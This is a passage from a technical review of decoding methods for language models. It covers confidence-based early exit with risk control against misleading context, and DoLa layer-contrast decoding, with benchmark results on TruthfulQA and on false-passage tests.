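The main experiments used eight classification tasks like those Halawi and colleagues used, such as sorting news by topic. The four models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and a LayerSkip version of each. Wynn and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration and the other half for testing. Each half had equal numbers of prompts with correct examples and prompts with permuted labels. The choice of confidence score (the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, or the entropy) made no significant difference.

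The average loss stayed within the tolerance for every model and task. It also stayed within the tolerance when 10%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the prompts had correct examples. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system evaluated 53% fewer layers on average than with clipping, another way of setting the threshold. The saving over an ordinary run of the full model is a different figure.

Another experiment tested short written answers, using T5-Large on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Some questions can be answered from the paragraph. People wrote the others so that the paragraph doesn't answer them but does contain a plausible wrong answer. The average loss again stayed within the tolerance, and rescaling used up to 81.8% fewer layers than clipping.

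At the chosen thresholds, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer on 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones. On the misleading questions where it fell back, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the system intervenes when it should. The fallback does seem to pick out bad context better than chance, but it is rarely triggered, and it helped on only about 2% of the misleading questions (71% of 3.0%). In a separate test at a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot answer would have been better on about 20% of the misleading questions. If the thresholds are comparable, the fallback catches roughly one in ten of the cases where the zero-shot answer would be better.

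Part of the reason is the rule for answers of several tokens. The system discards the paragraph only if no token in the answer reaches the threshold at any layer, so a single easy word can be enough to keep a misleading answer. Wynn and colleagues also tried discarding the paragraph if any token missed the threshold, but the system then discarded it every time. When they used the average confidence instead, the system discarded it about 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.1, and at least 99% of the time at 0.3 or higher. None of these rules separates helpful paragraphs from misleading ones well.

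The scoring also raises some doubt. SQuAD 2.0 has no answers for its unanswerable questions, so Wynn and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write up to five acceptable answers for each. The 71% therefore depends on how good those answers are and on whether such questions have a right answer.

The related study *Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies risk control to the number of reasoning steps a model writes. It uses two thresholds, so the model stops when its confidence is either high enough to answer or too low to justify continuing. Adding a lower threshold across layers might let the present system detect unhelpful context partway through, whereas it now has to run every layer before it can fall back.

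### Confidently wrong early layers

All of this assumes that confidence is a sign that an answer is right, which isn't true in the early layers. Wynn and colleagues found that these layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. If the model could exit at any layer, a threshold low enough to permit early exits would also let many of these mistakes through. They therefore allow exits only in the second half of the model, from layer 16 of 32. They chose that cutoff based on accuracy and confidence across the layers of their own models, and say other applications may need a different one.

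The cutoff leaves the safeguard little room to work. Halawi and colleagues found that false examples begin to lower accuracy in Llama 2 7B somewhere between layers 13 and 17, which is about where the first exit is permitted. If the model reaches high confidence only at layer 25, its answer may already reflect the false labels. The fallback doesn't help in that case, because the answer is confident enough to be returned. A confidence rule can also pass over correct early answers, as it did in Kaya and colleagues' image networks.

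Elhoushi and colleagues found that an ordinary model can be much less accurate at its middle layers than at its final layer. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 66.5% at its final layer and 27.6% at layer 16. Llama 2 7B lost much less, falling from 46.0% to 38.9%. On Natural Questions, which requires written answers, Llama 3 8B fell from 30.3% to zero. The classification tasks in the risk-control experiments are easier for a middle layer because the system only has to compare a few labels.

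LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al.) improves the middle layers by skipping layers at random during training, more often towards the end of the model, and by training the output step to predict the next token from earlier layers. This raised Llama 3 8B's MMLU score at layer 16 to 38.1%, but lowered its final score to 60.5%. Better early exits may therefore mean a weaker model on ordinary questions, and the safeguard loses the advantage of needing no retraining.

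Longer answers make the problem worse. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, three models solved all 60 arithmetic word problems when run in full, but only 10, 12 and 28 of them with early exit at half depth and a confidence threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brought the scores to 11, 34 and 40. A standard check did not reveal this drop. In one model, 87% of the early tokens were among the full model's plausible choices, the best result for any of the seven kinds of text in the study. Most of those tokens were routine explanation, but whether the answer was right depended on the few that carried the numbers. This experiment used no misleading context, so the errors come from early exit itself. The loss that Wynn and colleagues define would count these errors if the calibration set had checkable answers, because it scores the finished answer instead of individual tokens.

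### Gains on helpful context can hide harm

A more basic limit comes from the guarantee itself, which covers the average over helpful and harmful context together. Suppose half the calibration prompts contain helpful context and half contain harmful context. At some threshold, the context changes the error rate by −0.20 in the helpful half and by +0.25 in the harmful half. The average loss is

0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025

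This is below 0.05, so the threshold passes if the calibration set is large enough. But a user whose context is harmful still loses 25 percentage points of accuracy, a loss that the other group's gains offset in the average.

Harmful context is probably much rarer than this in ordinary use, which weakens the protection further. If it occurs in one prompt out of 20, it can add at most 0.05 to the average, even if the model gets all of those questions wrong. A small gain on the other 19 would bring the average below the tolerance. That the guarantee held with 95% correct examples is therefore little evidence of what happens on the remaining 5%.

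Clipping is stricter here because it counts gains as zero. In the example with equal halves, the clipped average would be at least 0.125, so the threshold would fail. With equal halves, a clipped average of 0.05 limits the average loss on harmful context to 0.10. Wynn and colleagues suggest clipping for applications where protection against bad prompts matters more than speed or the benefits of good ones. They also found that the loss on prompts with incorrect examples could still exceed the tolerance with clipping, as expected from this arithmetic. Rescaling saves more layers partly because it accepts thresholds that clipping would reject as too harmful.

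A limit on average error can fail when the mix of questions changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied systems that withhold an answer when the model is too uncertain. With a single threshold and an error budget of 10%, a moderate change in the mix of question groups pushed error over the budget in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by subject or difficulty, and tested each one more strictly so that all the guarantees would hold at once. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of their three models then stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of these two models answered no questions.

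That remedy requires knowing which group a question belongs to, but when a safeguard is in use, no one can tell it in advance whether the context is harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Learn-then-Test can control several risks at once. Since the people who build the calibration set know which of its prompts are harmful, an operator could require each threshold to pass one test on harmful prompts and another on helpful ones, then use a single threshold for all questions. The threshold in the example above would fail the test on harmful prompts by a wide margin.

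The task determines whether any useful threshold would pass both tests. Wynn and colleagues found that on some tasks one threshold could limit the harm and keep most of the benefit of correct examples, while on others limiting the harm meant losing more of the benefit. On those other tasks, separate tests might leave only thresholds so high that the system nearly always ignores the context. Wynn and colleagues leave guarantees for each group to future work.

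### When the calibration data no longer match

The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration set. In the example with equal halves, the average loss rises above 0.05 once harmful prompts make up more than about 56% of the total, even with the same model and threshold. In Wynn and colleagues' tests with other proportions, the calibration and test sets always had the same mix, so the tests don't show what happens when the mix changes after calibration. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers either, because they can choose inputs unlike anything in the calibration set.

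The confidence threshold needed can also depend on the kind of text. *One Size Does Not Fit All* looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable to the full model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model at half depth, this was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for the same explanations in Chinese. A threshold set on one kind of text could therefore be far too low for another, even if the proportion of harmful context stayed the same.

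Pagadala saw a failure of this kind. On the benchmarks used for development, a stricter selection rule with no formal guarantee kept the observed losses on new questions within one percentage point. On Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations that was not used in the selection, a trained stopping rule ended most runs early and lost 3.26 points. The model's built-in stopping signal stayed within the budget there, so the size of the risk depends on the confidence signal as well as the data.

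Bajpai and Hanawal, in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, argue that thresholds from a fixed validation set are unreliable because models can be overconfident in a wrong class and because the data change after deployment. They propose adjusting the threshold during use. For the context safeguard, the more direct remedy is to recalibrate whenever the traffic changes. This requires a fresh sample of prompts with known right answers, including enough examples of the new kinds of harmful context.

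## DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer's prediction

Early exit keeps an earlier layer's prediction and discards the later layers' changes to it. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", instead subtracts the earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's when scoring each candidate token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed the method to reduce factual errors when a model answers from what it learned in training, without retraining the model or giving it documents.

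DoLa builds on evidence that a transformer handles grammar and plausible phrasing in its lower layers and adds facts in its higher ones. In the paper's example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the higher layers. Subtracting the earlier layer's prediction cancels most of Seattle's score and keeps most of Olympia's gain.

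### Contrasting two models

The subtraction comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which gives the same text to two separate models, one large and one small. It scores each possible next token by the log of its probability under the large model minus the log of its probability under the small one. Li and colleagues wanted more coherent and less repetitive prose. Small models produce repetitive or incoherent text more often than large ones, so a token that the small model also favours is more likely to make the text repetitive or incoherent.

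Subtraction alone can score nonsensical tokens too high and easy ones too low. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one. The ratio of these tiny probabilities is nearly 40,000, so "NetMessage" outscored every sensible word. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the right token scores close to zero, below some bad continuations.

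Li and colleagues solved both problems with a filter that keeps only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. The filter removes "NetMessage". After "unic", it keeps only "orn", which is therefore chosen despite its low score.

### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa keeps the subtraction and the filter but replaces the small model with an earlier layer of the same model. For each new token, it works as follows:

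1. Run the model once and apply its output step to the hidden state of each candidate layer, as the logit lens does.
2. Compare each candidate layer's probabilities with the final layer's. The layer that differs most becomes the contrast layer, which the paper calls the premature layer.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token x with the formula below, turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, and choose a token.

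score(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_contrast(x))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Seattle's probability rises from 0.50 at the contrast layer to 0.52 at the final layer, and Olympia's from 0.10 to 0.44. Ordinary greedy search would choose Seattle. All other tokens share the remaining 0.04, so none reaches the cutoff of 0.052. Seattle scores log(0.52/0.50) = 0.04 and Olympia scores log(0.44/0.10) = 1.48. After softmax, Olympia has a probability of about 81%.

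Step 2 measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two layers' predictions is zero when they are identical and, unlike KL divergence, is the same in either order. Chuang and colleagues chose the earlier layer that diverges most from the final one because a big change after that layer makes it more likely that the later layers have added facts. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, they saw predictions of names and dates keep changing until the last few layers. Predictions of function words, and of words copied from the question, had mostly settled by the middle layers.

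A count on news text supports this. When the next token was part of a name, the most different layer was one of layers 20 to 30 in 59% of cases. For other tokens, it was layer 0 in 76% of cases. Layer 0 is the latest token's representation before any attention, so a prediction read from it depends only on that token. Subtracting that prediction removes nothing that the rest of the prompt contributed, true or false.

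The logit lens often gives garbled readings of early layers, and these also differ greatly from the final prediction, so the rule can select a layer by mistake. Chuang and colleagues limit this risk by restricting the candidates to one block of layers. For LLaMA-7B the blocks are the lower and upper halves, and larger models have up to four. They choose the block by testing on a small set of questions with known answers. The upper layers did best on short factual answers and the lower layers on long passages and reasoning, so an operator needs labelled questions that resemble the intended task. Choosing the contrast layer at random instead made three of the four LLaMA models less accurate than ordinary decoding on a test of factual text completion.

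For written answers, DoLa also includes a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Without it, the method tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. DoLa needs no second model and increased the time per token by 1% to 8%.

The filter limits what DoLa can change. If the final layer gives the top token more than about 91% probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the filter removes all the others and DoLa picks the same token as ordinary decoding. DoLa therefore can't correct an error when something in the prompt has led the model to give a false token that much probability.

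### What TruthfulQA measures

DoLa's best-known results come from a test of popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because they hold a false belief. GPT-3, for example, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Lin and colleagues tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Within a model family, larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, which makes sense if models learn the misconceptions from human text and larger models learn that text better.

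These mistakes come from training, and the question alone is enough to trigger them, so they are not context-induced errors. A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore not direct evidence that a method resists a misleading prompt.

In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" is truthful by this standard, so Lin and colleagues also score whether an answer is informative. DoLa's main result combines the two scores.

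In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't pick from a list. Researchers compute how likely it is to produce each of several reference answers, some true and some false, and derive three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer is more likely than every false one.
- MC2 is the probability of all the true answers together, divided by that of all the reference answers.
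- MC3 is the share of a question's true answers that are more likely than every false one.

Suppose the best true answer has a probability of 0.05 and another true answer 0.01, while the two false answers have 0.03 and 0.01. The question counts as correct for MC1. It scores 0.06/0.10 = 60% on MC2, and 50% on MC3 because only one of the two true answers has a probability above 0.03.

### The original results

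The table shows percentage scores for the 2023 LLaMA models, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
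| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains on MC2 and on written answers were large at every model size. On MC1, only the smallest model clearly improved. With 817 questions, each MC1 score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the changes in the other three models could be noise. Mathematics scores fell slightly for the smallest model and rose by 1 to 3 points for the others. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, rose by 1 to 4 points. DoLa did not help GPT-2 Medium (335 million parameters), whose score on one test of factual completions fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

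About half of the MC2 gain for LLaMA-7B depends on leaving out the final softmax when scoring answers. Chuang and colleagues did this only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, where they found it gave better results. With the softmax, MC2 was 52.2% instead of 63.8%, while MC1 barely changed. Without it, the answer scores are no longer probabilities, so the 63.8% isn't strictly comparable with the 40.6% for ordinary decoding.

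Their explanation that DoLa brings out facts from the higher layers also has a problem. When they always subtracted the prediction from layer 0, LLaMA-7B still scored 31.6% on MC1 and 61.7% on MC2, nearly as high as with the full method. Layer 0 comes before any processing, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding a layer just before the facts appear.

The results for written answers reflect both fewer non-answers and some corrected mistakes. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B declined to comment on 8% of the questions, down from 38%. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose because many more answers were informative. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment without DoLa, but with it claimed that they make hiding more difficult. One of the corrections changed the model's date for the signing of the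 Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776, to August 2.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has since lost credibility. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, to stop models from comparing the options and avoiding those that paraphrase one another. Such comparisons can't explain DoLa's gains, because the model never saw the options side by side, but a decoding rule could still score well by favouring the writing style of the true answers. DoLa's gains have also mostly failed to reappear on newer models.

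### Early exit and DoLa pull in opposite directions

A single formula covers both families of methods:

score(x) = a · log q_final(x) + b · log q_earlier(x)

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside filters and penalties, ordinary decoding has the coefficients (a, b) = (1, 0), early exit has (0, 1) and DoLa has (1, −1). For any two competing answers, the formula gives

new odds = (final odds)^a × (earlier odds)^b

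DoLa divides the odds between two candidate answers at the final layer by their odds at an earlier layer, so it picks whichever answer gained on the other between the two layers. Compared with ordinary decoding, this raises the odds of a wrong answer that was less likely than the right one at the earlier layer and lowers the odds of one that was more likely there.

Suppose a prompt contains a false document. At an earlier layer, the true answer has a probability of 0.55 and the false one 0.30. By the final layer, the document has shifted these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.60. Ordinary decoding favours the false answer by 0.60/0.35, or 1.7 to 1. Exiting at the earlier layer picks the true answer. DoLa scores the true answer log(0.35/0.55) = −0.45 and the false one log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69, which raises the odds for the false answer to 3.1 to 1.

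The next table compares this case with the Seattle example. It gives the odds of the wrong answer against the right one, so the method answers correctly when these odds are below 1.

| Method | (a, b) | Late layers add a fact | Late layers add the document's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Early exit | (0, 1) | 5.0 | 0.55 |
| DoLa | (1, −1) | 0.24 | 3.1 |

DoLa and early exit each correct the error that the other makes worse. DoLa was designed for cases where the later layers supply a fact that the earlier ones lacked, and it should help there. Early exit should help when the later layers replace a right answer with something from the context, as GPT-J's later layers did when the prompt contained false examples, but only if an earlier layer already predicts the right answer.

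Adding the earlier prediction instead of subtracting it gives a compromise between the two predictions. With a = 1, the true answer scores highest in the false-document case if b is above about 0.89, but the same setting makes the Seattle error worse. No fixed b corrects both errors, because the false-document case needs a positive b and the Seattle case needs a negative one.

A system could set the sign for each request if it had some indication of which source to trust. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) do this with Intent-Guided Decoding, described in a paper that shares the title *When Context Misleads* with the study of misleading examples discussed earlier. Their method compares answers to different prompts instead of different layers. One prompt tells the model to follow the retrieved passage, and three others make it answer from memory. The method then adjusts the ordinary next-token probability:

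p_new ∝ p_ordinary × (p_passage / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ favours the passage and a negative one favours the model's memory. The sign depends on the user's instruction and the model's confidence in each prediction. The method starts with a 0.9 probability that the passage should be trusted if the user asks for an answer strictly from it, and 0.3 if the user warns that it may mislead. Another step replaces the whole answer when the model clearly favours its answer from memory. On questions with false passages, the full method recovered up to 65.4 percentage points more correct answers than ordinary decoding with the same prompts. DoLa always subtracts the earlier layer's prediction, regardless of the instruction or the model's confidence.

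### The position of the contrast layer

The prediction that DoLa worsens context-induced errors assumes that the contrast layer predicts the true answer, before the false document has taken effect. DoLa doesn't select its contrast layer on this basis, and subtracting the predictions of other layers gives different results.

If the contrast layer is too early, the model may not have formed either answer yet. If both answers have a probability of 0.001 there, dividing by these equal values leaves their ratio unchanged, so the false answer keeps its lead of 1.7 to 1. In practice, errors in the logit lens's estimates could shift the ratio in either direction.

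If the contrast layer comes late, the model may already favor the false answer there. For example, a model might copy the false answer from the document by layer 16, giving it a probability of 0.70 and the true answer 0.20. Later layers might then change these to 0.50 and 0.45. The odds of the false answer against the true one would fall from 3.5 to 1.1. Dividing the final odds by the earlier odds gives 0.32, which is below 1, so DoLa picks the true answer. This could happen if false answers behave like the words that LLaMA-7B copied from the question, which had mostly settled by the middle layers.

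The harm should be greatest when the contrast layer sits just before the context begins to dominate the prediction. Halawi and colleagues found that this happens between layers 13 and 17 of Llama 2 7B when the context contains false examples. DoLa's upper block of candidate layers for a model of that depth starts at layer 16, so DoLa could easily pick a layer close to that point.

### Tests with false documents

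Several studies of retrieval have tested DoLa on questions whose accompanying passage contradicts what the model learned in training. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of 8,000 questions each and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept questions that the models could answer without a passage and changed the answer in the passage. One altered passage says that helium has atomic number 1. They measured how often a model repeated the false answer.

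DoLa made this more frequent in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. In the other two, the rate fell by about 1.1 points. For Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four models, it rose on all three datasets, for example from 75.4% to 78.5% on NQ-Swap, which replaces names and numbers in Wikipedia passages. The changes are mostly in the direction the formula predicts, but they are small. For Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, DoLa raised the rate from 70.2% to 71.4%, while context-aware decoding, which subtracts the model's prediction without the passage, raised it to 81.6%.

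Yu and colleagues count these increases as improvements. Their prompt told the models to use only the references provided, so repeating the passage followed the instruction. The same increases would be a fault in an assistant whose user wants the true answer. The instruction may also affect the size of the increases, because it already directed the models to follow the passage.

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that DoLa had almost no effect on NQ-Swap. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the passage's answer 60.6% of the time with ordinary decoding, 60.8% with a contrast layer from the lower half of the model and 61.0% with one from the upper half. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 76.1% to 76.0% with the lower half and 75.3% with the upper half. If DoLa strongly protected against false passages, or did serious harm, a test like this should have shown it.

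A third study also measured how often models answered from memory. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tested three models on two datasets, using example questions whose passages agreed with the models' memory. DoLa reduced the share of answers from memory in five of the six combinations. It also reduced the share taken from the false passage in five of the six. For Llama 2 7B on NQ-Swap, answers from memory fell from 22.2% to 16.5%, and answers from the false passage fell from 41.7% to 33.5%.

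A method that only shifted the balance towards the passage would have raised this second share. DoLa seems to have made the models worse at giving either answer. The decline was largest in Gemma 2 9B, whose passage answers on NQ-Swap fell from 46.0% to 15.9%, although this figure varied a lot between runs. On both datasets, Llama 3 8B changed by less than the variation between runs. In the four Llama combinations, the ratio of passage answers to remembered ones rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0 for Llama 2 7B. That fits the prediction, but Zhao and colleagues measured the two kinds of answers in separate comparisons and may have tuned DoLa differently for each.

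The evidence therefore gives little reason to use DoLa against false documents. It suggests that DoLa pushes some models slightly towards the passage, and either has no effect on others or makes them worse in general. The strong amplification in the worked example remains a prediction about cases where the contrast layer holds the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues also studied the models' hidden states, and their results may help explain why the measured effects are small. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a hidden state whether the passage conflicted with the model's memory, and these worked best in the middle layers. From layer 19 onwards, the hidden states differed clearly in shape between runs that ended in the passage's answer and runs that ended in the remembered one. When Chuang and colleagues counted contrast layers in news text, the contrast layer for names was usually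 one of layers 20 to 30. If the same holds for answers to these questions, DoLa often subtracts a prediction that the passage has already influenced, which cancels out much of that influence.

Yu and colleagues explain the late layers differently. In their account, the passage has partly influenced the answer by the middle of the model, but the model's own knowledge has not yet had its full effect, so late layers can pull the answer back towards memory. DoLa should then strengthen the remembered answer, but in their results it usually strengthened the passage's answer. Settling what the late layers do would require measuring both answers' probabilities at the contrast layer and the final layer for the same questions, because answer rates alone can't show it.

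## Does DoLa work on newer models?

DoLa's best-known gains came from the LLaMA models of early 2023. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on ten models from seven families, including LLaMA-7B. They found a flaw in the original scoring, and after they corrected it, DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of only LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the two oldest models in the set.

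### A bonus for long answers

With ordinary decoding, an answer's score in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax when they tested DoLa this way, so its token scores could be above zero. Da Silva and colleagues found that the scores were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total.

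Suppose a true answer has 12 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and a false one has 6 tokens with an average of 1.2. The true answer has the higher total (9.6 versus 7.2) because it is longer, even though the false one gained more per token between the two layers. The right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often the longest, so a total that favors longer answers can appear to measure truthfulness.

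To measure the effect of this bias, Da Silva and colleagues added it to ordinary decoding, without using any earlier layer. They shifted the final layer's logits to make them all positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 score rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.8% they got from DoLa with the original scoring. The length bonus raised MC2 by 5 to 21 points in all ten models, and on MC1 it beat DoLa with the original scoring in every model.

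With the softmax restored, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 only to 52%, as Chuang and colleagues had also found. MC1 still rose from 26% to 32%.

Even this smaller gain depended on switching off DoLa's filter for unlikely tokens. With the filter at its usual setting of 0.1, MC1 was 25.5%, against 25.7% for ordinary decoding, and MC2 was 44%. The filter may suit this test badly because people wrote the reference answers, using words the model would rarely choose. But a model that writes its own answers needs the filter to keep out nonsensical tokens, so switching it off is a poor choice for practical use, even though that gave the best multiple-choice results.

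### Results for the ten models

Da Silva and colleagues began each prompt with six questions and their correct answers. For each model they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six filter settings, and reported the combination with the highest MC1. This favours DoLa, since ordinary decoding had no settings to tune. They also used the news portion of FACTOR, a test in which a model scores one true continuation of a passage and several false ones.

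The table gives percentages, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
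| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B improved on both tests. Pythia did better on TruthfulQA but worse on FACTOR, where switching off the filter cut its accuracy to 28%. Most of the other models hardly changed, and the two Qwen models got worse on TruthfulQA. The 17-point drop in Qwen 2 72B's MC2 comes partly from choosing the setting by MC1. With the usual filter, its MC2 was 60% and its MC1 38%, both still lower than with ordinary decoding.

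The paper's appendix gives different baselines for some models. Its MC1 baseline for Qwen 2 7B, 35.5%, is probably a copying error, because the baseline matches one of the DoLa runs to four decimal places on all three TruthfulQA scores. Using it would turn DoLa's loss into a gain of about two points. For Llama 3 70B, the appendix shows DoLa losing 1.5 points on MC1 instead of making no difference.

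### True and false answers rise together

Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track, layer by layer, the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both stayed low through most of the layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa relies on the pattern in the Seattle and Olympia example, where only the right answer rises late. If both answers are equally unlikely at the contrast layer, the subtraction can't separate them. That would explain why DoLa had so little effect on most of the newer models, but not why it made the Qwen models worse.

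The cause of the late rise is unclear. Da Silva and colleagues suspected a second stage of pretraining, in which many recent models train on better text at a lower learning rate. They tested this on OLMo, the only model whose intermediate versions were public at the time. The late rise had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage, and the second stage made no significant difference. They also found no link with architectural features such as the number of layers or attention heads.

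By contrast, in Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to match another model's predictions, the logit lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 even in the early layers. Subtracting such a confident prediction heavily penalises that token, which may be why DoLa made Gemma's answers so much worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests with false passages.

### Other reports on newer models

In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa raised MC1 from 28% to 88% for Qwen3-8B and from 18% to 54% for Llama 3.2 3B, but it lowered MC2 from 81% to 17% for the first model and from 74% to 42% for the second. The paper attributes this to overspecialisation "toward narrow factual cues", but a scoring problem seems more likely. If the best true answer beats every false one on 88% of the questions, the true answers should normally have much more than 17% of the probability. The baselines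 are also odd, since a 3-billion-parameter model with an MC2 of 74% would be well ahead of every model that Da Silva and colleagues tested, including those with 70 billion parameters or more.

Other papers extend DoLa. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose the contrast layer. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) adapts DoLa to T5 models, aiming to make them follow instructions more faithfully.

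### Confident errors after post-training

The ten models in Da Silva and colleagues' tests appear to have had no post-training, unlike the assistants that people use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They looked for wrong answers that a model gave with near certainty, measured by the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

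p̄ = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_T)^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and an error counts as confident if p̄ is at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors. The post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many as their base models. In one of these errors, a post-trained model said that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

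Huang and colleagues then tried to remove these errors without retraining. The next table shows their summary for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which made 324 confident errors in this test. An error counts as removed if the model corrects it, hedges or declines to answer.

| Method | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
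| Prompt that asks the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Declining to answer when entropy is high | 4.8% | 97.0% |

DoLa ranked first, but it removed only 27 errors, five more than the majority vote. The comparison with prompting is less certain because the summary may combine figures from different models. The paper's fuller results give the same 65.2% for Qwen3-8B, where the prompt removed 74.8% of the errors.

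The method that Huang and colleagues call DoLa is also simpler than the original:

new logits = final logits − 0.2 × earlier logits

The earlier layer is fixed at two or four layers before the end, whereas DoLa picks a layer for each token and subtracts its prediction at full strength. The results are therefore better evidence about layer contrast in general than about DoLa's own rule.

A larger test covered four post-trained models and included a control that repeated ordinary greedy decoding. A few errors disappeared even in the control, presumably because of small differences between the runs.

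| Model | Errors removed, control | Errors removed, DoLa | Right answers kept, control | Right answers kept, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.8% | 98.3% |

DoLa's benefit over the control was between 0.2 and 5.2 percentage points. The largest benefit was on Qwen3-8B, where DoLa removed about 34 confident errors but spoiled 117 right answers.

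### Changing the layer and the strength

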